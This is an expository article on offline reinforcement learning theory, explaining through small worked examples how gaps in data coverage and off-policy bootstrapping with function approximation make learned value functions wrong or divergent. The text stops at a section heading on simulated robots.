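# How gaps in exploration data limit what a learned value function can know

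## Value functions, the Bellman equation and data coverage

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. Many methods learn a value function, which estimates how much future reward each situation will lead to, and the agent then prefers actions with high estimates. The estimates come from records of situations, actions and what followed, and no practical dataset contains everything an agent could do.

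Suppose an agent always walks down the same corridor, past a closed door. To choose between walking on and opening the door, it needs a value for each action, but its data covers only walking. It still assigns a value to opening the door, which may be an arbitrary initial guess or the output of a neural network fitted to other situations. Whether that value does any harm depends on how the agent computes its other values and which policy the values are for.

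### States, rewards and values

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its original value. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses the common name "effective horizon" for $1/(1-\gamma)$ because it sets the time scale over which later rewards still matter. The effective horizon is 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and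 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

There are two kinds of value function. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum when the agent takes action $a$ first, even if $\pi$ would have chosen another, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. An agent that has Q can compare actions without a model of where each one leads, so Q is the more convenient of the two for learning to act.

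Suppose the corridor has three squares and an exit, and walking moves the agent forward one square. Walking from square 3 through the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Every other step gives 0. The door at square 2 opens on an empty closet, where the episode ends with no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy that always walks, the value of walking is 1 at square 3, 0.9 at square 2 and 0.81 at square 1. The value of opening the door is 0, but an agent that has never opened it cannot learn this from its records.

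### The two Bellman equations

The value at square 1 is just 0.9 times the value at square 2. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, states this one-step relation in general. For a fixed policy it reads

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

For the best achievable values, $Q^*$, a maximum over the next action replaces the average:

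$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

An agent that knows $Q^*$ acts optimally by taking the highest-valued action in each state.

In the door example, the average and the maximum give very different results. Suppose the agent keeps its values in a table, and the entry for opening the door is 2 when it should be 0. Under the fixed-policy equation, this mistake doesn't affect the rest of the table, because the policy never opens the door and the entry gets zero weight in the average. Square 1 keeps its correct value of 0.81. With the maximum, the value at square 1 becomes $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, more than double the correct value. The agent has walked through square 1 on every run and its records there are accurate, but the error comes from a state-action pair that the records don't contain.

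Each equation has exactly one solution, which can be found by starting from any guess, putting it into the right-hand side, taking the result as the new guess, and repeating. Every round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ forty-four rounds bring it below 1 percent of its starting size. But this guarantee applies to a procedure that updates every state-action pair in every round. If the door's entry is never updated, the other entries settle at values based on its wrong number.

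### Bootstrapping and averaging

A learner normally lacks the transition probabilities and has to work from samples. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, treat the fitted-Q algorithm as the theoretical prototype of many popular methods of this sort. Its data are transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, and one step of it goes as follows. Take the current estimate $f_{k-1}$. For each recorded transition compute a target,

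$$y = r + \gamma f_{k-1}(s',\pi),$$

where $f_{k-1}(s',\pi)$ is the average of the estimate over the actions $\pi$ would take in $s'$. (To learn $Q^*$, use the maximum instead.) Then choose the new estimate $f_k$ by ordinary least squares, so that $f_k(s,a)$ comes as close as possible to $y$ across the dataset, and go round again.

This is ordinary regression, except that the label contains the learner's own previous estimate. Training toward such a target is called bootstrapping. The pair $(s,a)$ and the arrival state $s'$ always come from the data, but the next action $a'$ may not. If $\pi$ or the maximum selects an action that the data does not contain for $s'$, the target includes a value that no recorded transition supports.

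The Bellman error of an estimate $f$ is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and the temporal-difference (TD) error is the version computed from a single transition. The quantity of real interest is the value error, the difference between $f$ and the true values. By a classical inequality, the largest value error is at most the largest Bellman error divided by $1-\gamma$. Both maxima are over all pairs, whether or not they appear in the data, but a learner can measure Bellman error only on the pairs it has. In the corridor with the wrong door entry, all three recorded transitions have zero TD error once square 1 has settled at 1.8, yet the estimate at square 1 is off by 0.99.

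Monte Carlo estimation does not bootstrap, so no estimate depends on another. It follows each episode to its end, adds up the discounted rewards that came after each visit to a state-action pair, and averages these returns. In the corridor, the return from square 1 is 0.81 on every run, so the average is 0.81 whatever value the table holds for the door. The door's entry remains wrong, but the error does not spread to other entries.

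Bootstrapping avoids two problems with estimating values from the returns of whole episodes. Long episodes give noisy returns, and, more seriously, the returns reflect the policy that collected them. Evaluating a different policy requires importance sampling, which reweights each episode by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, a product with one factor per step. Jiang and Xie illustrate the difficulty with an environment that has one state and two actions, where the data come from choosing either action with equal probability. To estimate the value of always taking the first action over $H$ steps, importance sampling uses only the episodes in which that action was chosen at every step, and gives each of them a weight of $2^H$. At $H = 20$, only about one episode in a million receives any weight. Yet a modest number of records of each action is enough to learn everything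 about this environment. Bootstrapped methods can use those records step by step because every history passes through the same state, and they need so much less data that people accept the risk of bootstrapping.

### Behaviour, target and greedy policies

The phrase "states the policy never visits" is ambiguous because it could refer to any of three policies. The behaviour policy collected the data. The target policy is the one the learner is trying to evaluate or learn. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest current estimated value in each state, and in many algorithms it is also the target policy.

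The data contain no record of state-action pairs that the behaviour policy never visits, so any value learned for them is a guess or an extrapolation. This is a problem when the target policy does visit those pairs. Values at pairs the target policy never visits do not affect the true values along its path, and if the value function is stored as a table, errors at those pairs do not affect the estimates along that path either.

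With a greedy target, the set of such pairs keeps changing, because any update can change the policy and a single overestimate can lead it to new states or actions. In the corridor, the behaviour policy always walks past the door, but the greedy policy opens it because the table gives that action a value of 2. An agent that could act on this estimate would open the door, find the closet, and lower the value toward 0. In offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset without further interaction, the value stays at 2. Being able to act does not by itself correct an estimate that is too low. If the closet held a reward of 5 and the table value were 0, a purely greedy agent would never open the door.

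### Coverage as a number

To say how well data suit a policy, one needs a measure of where the policy goes. The occupancy of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends at each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. For the walking policy in the corridor, the shares are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081 for the three squares, 0 for the door, and 0.729 for the time after the exit.

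Occupancy matters because of an exact identity, which Jiang and Xie use to trace how errors propagate. Take any estimate $f$ and use it to predict the total reward of a policy $\pi$. The error of that prediction equals the average Bellman error of $f$ under the occupancy of $\pi$, divided by $1-\gamma$. So Bellman error needs to be small where the target policy goes. What training can make small is Bellman error where the data are. The concentrability coefficient converts one into the other:

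$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)},$$

where $d^D$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. By convention $0/0$ counts as 0, so pairs that neither the policy nor the data contain do no damage, and a positive number over 0 counts as infinity. The mean squared Bellman error under the target policy is at most $C_\pi$ times the mean squared Bellman error under the data. For a method that minimizes Bellman error directly, Jiang and Xie derive a bound on the prediction error that grows with $\sqrt{C_\pi / n}$ for $n$ transitions, provided the function class also satisfies a condition known as Bellman completeness. A coefficient four times as large therefore takes four times the data for the same guarantee.

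Consider one state with two actions, left and right, and a dataset in which 90 percent of the records are left.

| Target policy | Concentrability coefficient |
|---|---|
| Always left | 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11 |
| Left or right with equal probability | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 |
| Always right | 1 / 0.1 = 10 |

Deleting the records of right lowers the first coefficient to 1 and makes the other two infinite. The same data can be nearly ideal for one question and useless for another, so "good coverage" means little unless the policy is specified.

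Theorists distinguish two standards of coverage. All-policy coverage limits the coefficient for every candidate policy, so the worst row of the table determines whether the data meet it. Single-policy coverage limits the coefficient only for one comparison policy, usually the best. Chen and colleagues note that in a problem with a single state, the best policy's coefficient is one divided by the best action's share of the data. If left is the better action, the dataset above has an excellent coefficient of 1.11.

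An excellent coefficient does not protect a naive learner, as a two-action example from Chen and colleagues shows. The actions have mean rewards of 1 and 0, and each observed reward carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The dataset holds $N-1$ records of the better action and one of the worse, so for large $N$ the best policy's coefficient is very close to 1. A learner that picks the action with the higher observed average chooses wrongly whenever the single record of the worse action is at least 1 (probability at least 0.15) and the better action's average is below 1 (probability 0.5). Its expected loss is therefore at least 0.075. Increasing $N$ doesn't help, because the extra records all go to the action that was already well measured. The corridor example has the same problem, with no records instead of one, because taking a maximum favours poorly measured values that are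 too high. Chen and colleagues analyse a remedy called pessimism, which lowers estimates where records are few.

### Shared parameters and the Watkins-Dayan condition

So far the values have mostly been stored in a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. Large problems have far too many states for that, so learners use function approximation, which represents values with shared parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. An update at one state then changes the estimates at others, and the unopened door gets a value based on its resemblance to things in the data. That value may be a good guess or a very bad one, and the error in such values for rare or missing pairs is called extrapolation error. Realizability is the assumption that the true value function is among those the learner can represent. This assumption would help a great deal in most statistical problems,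 but it is often not enough when the learner uses bootstrapping. Distribution shift is a difference between the states and actions in the training data and those that occur when the learned policy is used.

The classical guarantee for learning values from experience concerns Q-learning, which applies the maximum version of the Bellman equation to one transition at a time. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent changes a single entry,

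$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\big],$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves toward the target. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 in a finite environment with bounded rewards. The learning rates have to shrink at a suitable pace: for each pair their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite. The most important condition, in their own assessment, is that the data include infinitely many trials of every action in every state. The trials need not follow one another in a continuous run, so it does not matter how the agent came to be in each state, only that every pair keeps coming up.

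Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this condition may look strong, but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. The corridor shows why some such condition is unavoidable. An agent that never opens the closet door collects the same records whether the closet is empty or full of money, so it cannot use them to tell which is true. The proof also assumes a lookup table, and they cite Watkins's earlier thesis for the finding that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations.

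Real datasets are finite, so they can only approximate the condition, and a robot or a game of Go has too many states for a table. The next nine cases show what happens to learned values when state-action pairs are missing from the data, when shared parameters replace the table, or both.

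## Two-state processes whose values cannot be learned from the data

The smallest case has two states and no choice of action. Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020) built it in *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* to show that learning can fail even with infinite data. State A leads to state B with reward 0. State B always leads back to itself and gives the same reward $r$ each time. The dataset can contain any number of transitions from A to B, but it contains none out of B.

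With a discount of 0.9 and $r$ anywhere between 0 and 1, B is worth $r/(1-0.9) = 10r$, and A, one step earlier, is worth $9r$. A's value is therefore 0 if $r = 0$ and 9 if $r = 1$. These two processes produce exactly the same records, so any algorithm returns the same estimate for A in both. An estimate of 4.5 is off by 4.5 in each, and any other estimate is off by more in one of them.

Unsurprisingly, B's value is unknown. The example is interesting because it satisfies two conditions that are sufficient in ordinary regression. Amortila and colleagues use a linear value function. Each state has a known number, its feature $\varphi$, and the learner looks for a weight $\theta$ such that $\varphi(s)\,\theta$ is the value of $s$. They set $\varphi(A) = 0.9$ and $\varphi(B) = 1$.

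Realizability holds for every $r$ because the true values, $9r$ and $10r$, equal $0.9\theta$ and $\theta$ when $\theta = 10r$. Feature coverage also holds. It requires the data to vary in every direction of the feature space, so that no part of the weight vector goes unmeasured. Formally, features have length at most 1, and the average of $\varphi\varphi^\top$ over the data must have no eigenvalue close to zero. With a single feature, that matrix is the number $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and its largest possible value is 1.

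Each record of A holds only one step of reward, so the learner has to use its own estimate at B for the rest of the label. The bootstrapped target for A is $0 + 0.9\theta$, which equals the current estimate for A. The TD error is therefore zero for every $\theta$, and the fitted-Q algorithm ends with the weight it started from. If each record instead included a noisy measurement of A's long-run value, regression would determine $\theta$. An average of 9 would give $\theta = 10$, and therefore the value of B, without a single visit to B.

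The concentrability coefficient does reflect the problem. It is infinite because an agent that starts in A spends 10 percent of its discounted time there and 90 percent in B, which the data do not cover. Good coverage of features therefore does not make up for missing coverage of states.

More features do not help either. Amortila and colleagues make $d$ copies of the process, give each copy its own feature, and spread the data evenly over the $d$ copies of A. Every eigenvalue is then $0.81/d$, and every copy of B is still unknown. (Wang, Foster and Kakade had earlier shown, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, that the data needed can grow exponentially with that number. With discounting, no amount is enough.)

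So far the learner has only had to predict values. Amortila and colleagues make it choose by adding a second action at A, which leads with reward 0 to a new state C that gives an unknown reward $r'$ forever. The data now contain both actions at A and nothing from B or C. The two actions are worth $9r$ and $9r'$, which can independently be anything from 0 to 9. Suppose a learner picks the action toward B with probability $p$. Its expected loss is $9(1-p)$ if B gives 1 and C gives 0, and $9p$ if B gives 0 and C gives 1. At least one of these losses is 4.5 or more, so no learner can guarantee a near-optimal choice, however many times the data include each action at A.

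### A missing pair is a missing equation

For the two-state process the Bellman equations are

$$V(A) = 0.9\,V(B), \qquad V(B) = r + 0.9\,V(B).$$

The data give the equation for A but not for B. This leaves one equation in two unknowns, and every point on the line $V(A) = 0.9\,V(B)$ satisfies it.

The same counting works for any finite process. With a fixed policy and $N$ state-action pairs, the Bellman equations form a linear system,

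$$(I - \gamma P^\pi)\,Q = r,$$

where $P^\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving from each pair to each next pair. There are $N$ equations for $N$ unknowns, and since $\gamma < 1$ the system has exactly one solution. Records of a pair supply the numbers in that pair's row. A pair without records has no row, and if $m$ rows are missing, an $m$-dimensional family of value functions fits the data perfectly. Which member of the family a learner returns depends on its starting values or on how it extrapolates. Only outside knowledge, such as a limit on the size of rewards, can narrow the family down.

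A missing equation does not spoil every unknown, though. Suppose the data determine the equations exactly everywhere except at the gap, and write $\Delta(s)$ for the value error at state $s$. Subtract the true Bellman equation from the one the estimate satisfies. The reward cancels, which leaves

$$\Delta(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta(s')]$$

at every state the data cover. In a deterministic chain, an error $e$ at the gap becomes $\gamma e$ one step upstream and $\gamma^k e$ at $k$ steps upstream. At a discount of 0.9 it takes 22 steps for the error to fall below a tenth of its size. At 0.99 it takes 230, and the error can also start out larger, since values with rewards between 0 and 1 then range up to 100 instead of 10.

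If transitions are random, the error is an average over paths:

$$\Delta(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^{\tau}\,\Delta(s_\tau)\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps before the policy first reaches a gap, and paths that never reach one contribute zero. A 10 percent chance of reaching the gap in exactly five steps passes on $0.1 \times 0.9^5$, about 6 percent of $e$.

For a tabular value function, this formula gives the exact limit of the damage from a gap. A gap affects the estimates only at states from which the evaluated policy can reach it, so states past the gap and states on branches that never lead to it keep their correct values. Since rewards are bounded, the largest possible error shrinks with distance from the gap. At a discount of 0.9, a gap forty-four steps away can shift a value by less than 0.1 out of a possible 10.

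In the two-state process, a single record of B would restore the missing equation, because B's reward and transition never vary. If rewards were noisy, one record would give only a rough estimate of B's value. An error of 0.1 in the estimated reward at B becomes an error of 1 in the value of B, since the same error counts again at every future step.

### Untried actions and proofs of optimality

Because the equation for $Q^*$ takes a maximum over actions, an overestimate of one untried action can inflate the values of well-sampled states, as in the example of the unopened door. The maximum also makes it much harder to establish that a policy is the best one.

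Suppose plentiful data show that a policy earns 6 from some state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.9, so an action that nobody has tried there could be worth anything up to 10. The data settle what the policy earns and leave open whether it is optimal. To prove optimality one has to show that

$$Q^*(s,a) \le V^\pi(s)$$

for every action $a$ at every state $s$ the policy visits. This is a statement about actions the policy never takes and everything that could follow them.

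An upper bound on the untried action's value can be enough to rule it out, and the bound doesn't have to come from trials. If the rules of a game guarantee that the action ends the episode with a reward of at most 1, its value cannot exceed 6 and there is no need to try it. If the rules guarantee only that its immediate reward is 0, the bound is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the action could still be better. Endless trials of every action, as in Watkins and Dayan's proof, would make such bounds unnecessary. In practice, a claim that a learned policy is optimal depends on assumptions about the untried actions.

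### Shared weights and the Tsitsiklis-Van Roy example

When values are stored in a table, errors spread only backwards, to states that can lead to the gap in the data. When states share parameters, errors can also reach later states and states with no path to the gap. These errors can cause further errors, and John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy found an example of this small enough to work through by hand.

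State 1 leads to state 2, and all rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The learner has one weight $w$. It values state 1 at $w$ and state 2 at $2w$, so $w = 0$ is exactly right. It uses the standard TD update, which moves an estimate toward its target while treating the target as a constant:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]\,\varphi(s).$$

With a discount of 0.9 and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, an update at state 1 gives

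$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0.9 \cdot 2w - w) = 1.08\,w.$$

If $w$ starts at 1, the estimate at state 1 is 1 and its target is 1.8, so the update raises $w$ to 1.08. This also raises the estimate at state 2 to 2.16 and the target for state 1 to 1.944, so the distance between state 1's estimate and its target grows from 0.8 to 0.864. If the learner updates only state 1, $w$ grows about 2,200-fold in 100 updates. Each update multiplies $w$ by $1 + 0.8\alpha$, so a smaller step size $\alpha$ slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

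Updates at state 2 move $w$ in the opposite direction. If state 2 ends the episode with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise leads back to itself, its expected target is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 2w = 1.62w$, which is $0.38w$ below its estimate. Because the feature of state 2 is 2, the expected change in $w$ is $-0.76\,\alpha w$, compared with $+0.8\,\alpha w$ for an update at state 1. An agent acting in this process visits state 1 once per episode and state 2 ten times on average, so at on-policy frequencies the decreases from state 2 far outweigh the increases from state 1. The table shows the outcome when each step averages the expected updates of the two states in a given proportion.

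| Weight on state 1 | Factor per step | $w$ after 100 steps, from $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.08 | about 2,200 |
| 75% | 1.041 | about 56 |
| 50% | 1.002 | about 1.2 |
| 9% (on-policy) | 0.938 | about 0.002 |

When the two states have equal weight, the data have no gap, because both states are well represented and the policy visits each less than twice as often as the data do. Even so, $w$ grows, though slowly. The break-even point is about 49 percent.

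Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that on-policy data are safe for linear value functions. Kang measures the difference between two value functions by its mean square over the data. If the data follow the policy's own long-run distribution, the next states have the same distribution as the states, and averaging over next states cannot increase the mean square. The Bellman update therefore shrinks differences by the factor $\gamma$, and fitting the result with the available features cannot enlarge them. This argument fails for off-policy data, because a state can be rare in the data and still appear in most of the targets, as state 2 does when nearly all updates happen at state 1.

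Deep reinforcement learning systems often try to limit this feedback with a target network, a copy of the value network that stays fixed for a while and supplies the targets. Kang shows that if the learner fits each set of frozen targets completely before refreshing the copy, it is doing repeated regression, the same procedure as fitted-Q. In the two-state example with equal weights, the frozen targets are $1.8w$ for state 1 and $1.62w$ for state 2. Every function the learner can represent values state 2 at twice state 1, so it cannot match both targets, and the least-squares fit gives a new weight of $1.008w$. Each round therefore raises $w$ by 0.8 percent, even with unlimited data and each regression solved exactly. In Kang's own variant, state 2 never ends, the discount is 0.99, and 99 percent of the data come from state 1, so each complete refit nearly doubles $w$.

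Realizability holds in all these versions because $w = 0$ gives the true values. But they violate Bellman completeness, the stronger assumption that applying the Bellman update to any representable function gives another representable function. The update turns the pair $(w, 2w)$ into $(1.8w, 1.62w)$, which no single weight can produce unless $w = 0$.

### Baird's counterexample and the deadly triad

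A representation richer than a single weight for two states can still fail, as *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) shows with a counterexample. The version in common use has seven states, zero rewards and a discount of 0.99. One action leads to state 7 and the other to one of the remaining six at random. The behaviour policy mixes the actions so that all seven states are equally common in the data. The target policy always takes the action to state 7 and so stays there.

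The learner has eight weights and estimates the value of each of the first six states as $2w_i + w_8$ and of state 7 as $w_7 + 2w_8$. These weights can represent any assignment of values to the seven states. Every weight starts at 1 except $w_7$, which starts at 10, so the initial estimate is 3 for each of the first six states and 12 for state 7. Under the target policy, each of the six has a TD error of $0.99 \times 12 - 3 = 8.88$, and all six errors increase the shared weight $w_8$. The TD error at state 7 is only $-0.12$, so it barely offsets this increase, even though the state's feature for $w_8$ is twice as large. As $w_8$ rises, the estimate at state 7 rises too, which raises the targets of the other six states again, and the weights diverge.

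The weights diverge at any positive step size, even when every update uses exact expected values, so sampling noise is not the cause. They diverge because state 7 receives only one in seven updates, whereas on-policy data would consist almost entirely of state 7. Complete refits to frozen targets would converge here because the eight weights can match any targets exactly. Such refits do not converge in the Tsitsiklis-Van Roy example when both states are weighted equally, so a target network can prevent divergence in only the first of these examples.

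Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the combination behind both examples the deadly triad: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training. Removing any one of them stops the growth of $w$ in the two-state process. If each state has its own table entry, an update at state 1 doesn't change the value of state 2, so the target stays fixed. If the learner uses Monte Carlo returns, every target is 0 and each update at state 1 multiplies $w$ by 0.9. If the states are updated at on-policy frequencies, $w$ shrinks, as the table shows.

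The triad makes divergence possible but not certain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out that the deep Q-network (DQN) combines all three elements, yet it learned to play many Atari games. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023), neural networks converged even on Baird's example, which the paper notes specifically targets linear approximation. The counterexamples therefore refute a general guarantee of convergence, but they don't show how often a given system will fail.

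### Two different failures

Set the two small examples next to each other. In Amortila and colleagues' process, and in the Tsitsiklis-Van Roy process with updates only at state 1, the data are the same: one state leads to another with reward 0, and nothing is on record from there on. Only the features differ. For a linear value function, each recorded transition asks the weight to satisfy

$$\big[\varphi(s) - \gamma\,\varphi(s')\big]\,\theta = r.$$

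With features 0.9 and 1, the bracket is $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$, so the equation becomes $0 = 0$ and every $\theta$ satisfies it. With features 1 and 2, the bracket is $1 - 1.8 = -0.8$, and the only solution is $\theta = 0$, which is correct. TD diverges in this second case even though the data determine the correct answer.

(The answer is correct only because the true values fit the features. If state 2 paid 1 per step forever, the true values would be 9 and 10, no weight could represent them, and the same records would still yield 0.)

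A better algorithm can prevent the divergence. Least-squares TD solves the equation directly and gets $w = 0$ at once. Baird's residual algorithms minimize the squared TD error, taking the gradient through the target as well as the estimate. At state 1 the TD error is $0.8w$, so half its square has the gradient $0.64w$, and with a step size of 0.1 each update multiplies $w$ by 0.936. Neither method works in the process of Amortila and colleagues, where the residual gradient is zero for every $\theta$ and the least-squares solution is zero divided by zero.

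*Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) lists the drawbacks of these repairs. The computation per step in least-squares TD grows with the square of the number of parameters. Residual algorithms converge slowly and need two independent samples of the next state for each update. They need two because, when transitions are random, the average squared TD error includes the variance of the target. A learner that minimizes this error from single samples is partly making its values at the possible next states more alike, whether or not they should be.

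Gradient TD methods, introduced in 2008 and 2009, also follow the true gradient of a fixed objective, with modest computation per step. Yao (2023), in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, credits them with ending the divergence on Baird's example. The original version is slow, but a successor called TDC is nearly as fast as ordinary TD. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that TDC converges off-policy even with eligibility traces, which spread each TD error over recently visited states. Earlier proofs for that combination covered only variants that force the weights to stay within bounds.

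Another approach keeps ordinary TD but restricts the environment. The 2025 paper on reversible chains proves convergence for processes that, in the long run, make each transition as often as its reverse. The two-state example does not meet this condition, because state 2 never leads back to state 1.

### Stability proofs for neural networks

For neural networks, the main recent result concerns layer normalisation (LayerNorm), a common component that rescales a layer's outputs for each input to have mean zero and a standard overall size. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) prove in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* that off-policy TD is stable with LayerNorm and a mild penalty on large weights, provided the network is wide enough.

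Their proof splits the possible instability into a part due to off-policy data and a part due to the network's nonlinearity. For the off-policy part, consider a small change to the weights of the last layer. Say it moves the estimate at the current state by $a$ and the estimate at the next state by $b$. The change tends to grow if the average of

$$\gamma a b - a^2$$

is positive. For features 1 and 2 this is $1.8 - 1 = 0.8$, the growth rate found above. Whatever $a$ is, the expression can never exceed $\gamma^2 b^2/4$, so a limit on $b$ also limits the instability. LayerNorm provides such a limit, because the outputs of a normalised layer have bounded size at every state, however rare the state is in the data. The weight penalty then only has to outweigh a known constant.

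The two-state example shows the effect of the bound when its features are halved to 0.5 and 1, so that neither exceeds 1. The growth rate falls to $0.45 - 0.25 = 0.2$, and the cap is $0.81/4 = 0.2025$. A penalty that shrinks $w$ at a rate of 0.21 is enough to reverse the growth, whatever the proportion of the two states in the data.

The nonlinear part shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the network's width. The theorem proves that some finite width is enough but doesn't specify that width. When Gallici and colleagues ran Baird's counterexample, LayerNorm with a small penalty stabilised it. Most of the effect came from LayerNorm, and the penalty alone made relatively little difference. They advise using the penalty sparingly, because a strong one pulls all estimates toward zero. They also note that TD may still have value error at the point where it converges.

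Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, study networks with one hidden layer in the limit of infinitely many hidden units, adding random noise and a weight penalty to the updates. They compare the rate at which the noise and penalty would settle the network on the best fit to a fixed target with a measure of how sensitive the fitting problem is to changes in the target. If the settling rate is larger, the network converges exponentially fast to a single solution. The result extends to an off-policy version of Q-learning that favours varied actions.

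Here too stability has a price. When the network can represent the true values and the data come from the evaluated policy, the root-mean-square value error of the solution is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\,D},$$

where $\tau$ is the noise level and $D$ measures how far the weights that represent the true values are from those the noise and penalty favour. The noise that helps the network settle therefore also appears in the bound on its error, and a long effective horizon makes that bound looser.

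Several of these proofs assume that the data cover everything. Gallici and colleagues require samples from all states and actions, or from a process that keeps returning to all of its long-run distribution. The 2026 proof for TDC requires the behaviour policy to give every action a positive probability in every state and to be able to reach any state from any other. The process of Amortila and colleagues violates such conditions, and a stable algorithm does no better there than an unstable one. With a weight penalty, TD converges to $\theta = 0$, so its estimate for A is correct if the reward at B is 0 and off by 9 if the reward is 1.

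Something similar happened at a larger scale in Gallici and colleagues' experiments. Their stabilised Q-learning agent, which does without DQN's target network and large store of past experience, reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 Atari games. It fell short mainly in the games that are hard to explore. The agent usually takes the greedy action and occasionally a random one, and they suspect this exploration rule is too simple for those games.

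## Simulated robots: low Bellman error with wrong values

Hand-built examples prove that missing transitions can ruin a value function, but they don't show whether this happens in ordinary use. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) looked for the problem on simulated robots, using standard neural networks and datasets of a million transitions. They found that value functions with low Bellman error often did not have low value error, and that missing transitions were only part of the reason.

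### Two identities

For an estimate $Q$ of a fixed policy's values, write $\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the value error and

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - r(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q(s',a')]$$

for the Bellman error. The true values $Q^\pi$ satisfy the same equation with zero on the left. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the reward:

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta(s',a')].$$

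The Bellman error is a difference between two value errors, so errors with the same sign largely cancel. Suppose the discount is 0.99 and every estimate is too high by 1. The Bellman error is 0.01 everywhere. If each estimate is instead off by 1 in a random direction, the estimates are just as far from the truth, but the expected absolute Bellman error is 1, a hundred times larger.

To get the value error from the Bellman error, move the last term to the other side:

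$$\Delta(s,a) = \varepsilon(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta(s',a')].$$

This has the form of a Bellman equation in which $\varepsilon$ is the reward and $\Delta$ is the value. The value error is therefore the expected discounted sum of the Bellman errors from that pair onward:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \varepsilon(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

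This equals the average Bellman error under the policy's occupancy from $(s,a)$, divided by $1-\gamma$. Averaging over starting points gives the identity that Jiang and Xie use for a policy's total reward.

If the average absolute Bellman error over the policy's long-run distribution is $C$, these relations allow an average absolute value error anywhere from $C/(1+\gamma)$ to $C/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount of 0.99 and an average Bellman error of 1, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. It is 100 if every estimate is 100 too high, and about 0.5 if two states lead to each other and one estimate is about 0.5 too high while the other is about 0.5 too low.

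All this assumes the Bellman error is known at every pair the policy can reach. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if a single reachable pair is missing from the dataset, some value function has zero Bellman error on every stored transition and an arbitrarily large value error on at least one of them. The two-state process with no records of B is the simplest case.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, works through a slightly larger example about when to replace an engine. It has two mileage levels and two actions, keep and replace. The data cover every pair except replacement at high mileage. Rawat sets the estimate for that pair 10 too high and solves the other three Bellman equations exactly. The Bellman error is then zero on all three observed pairs, but their estimated values are 7.36 to 9.00 too high, and the true values are only about 4 to 5.

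### Five robots and increasingly noisy data

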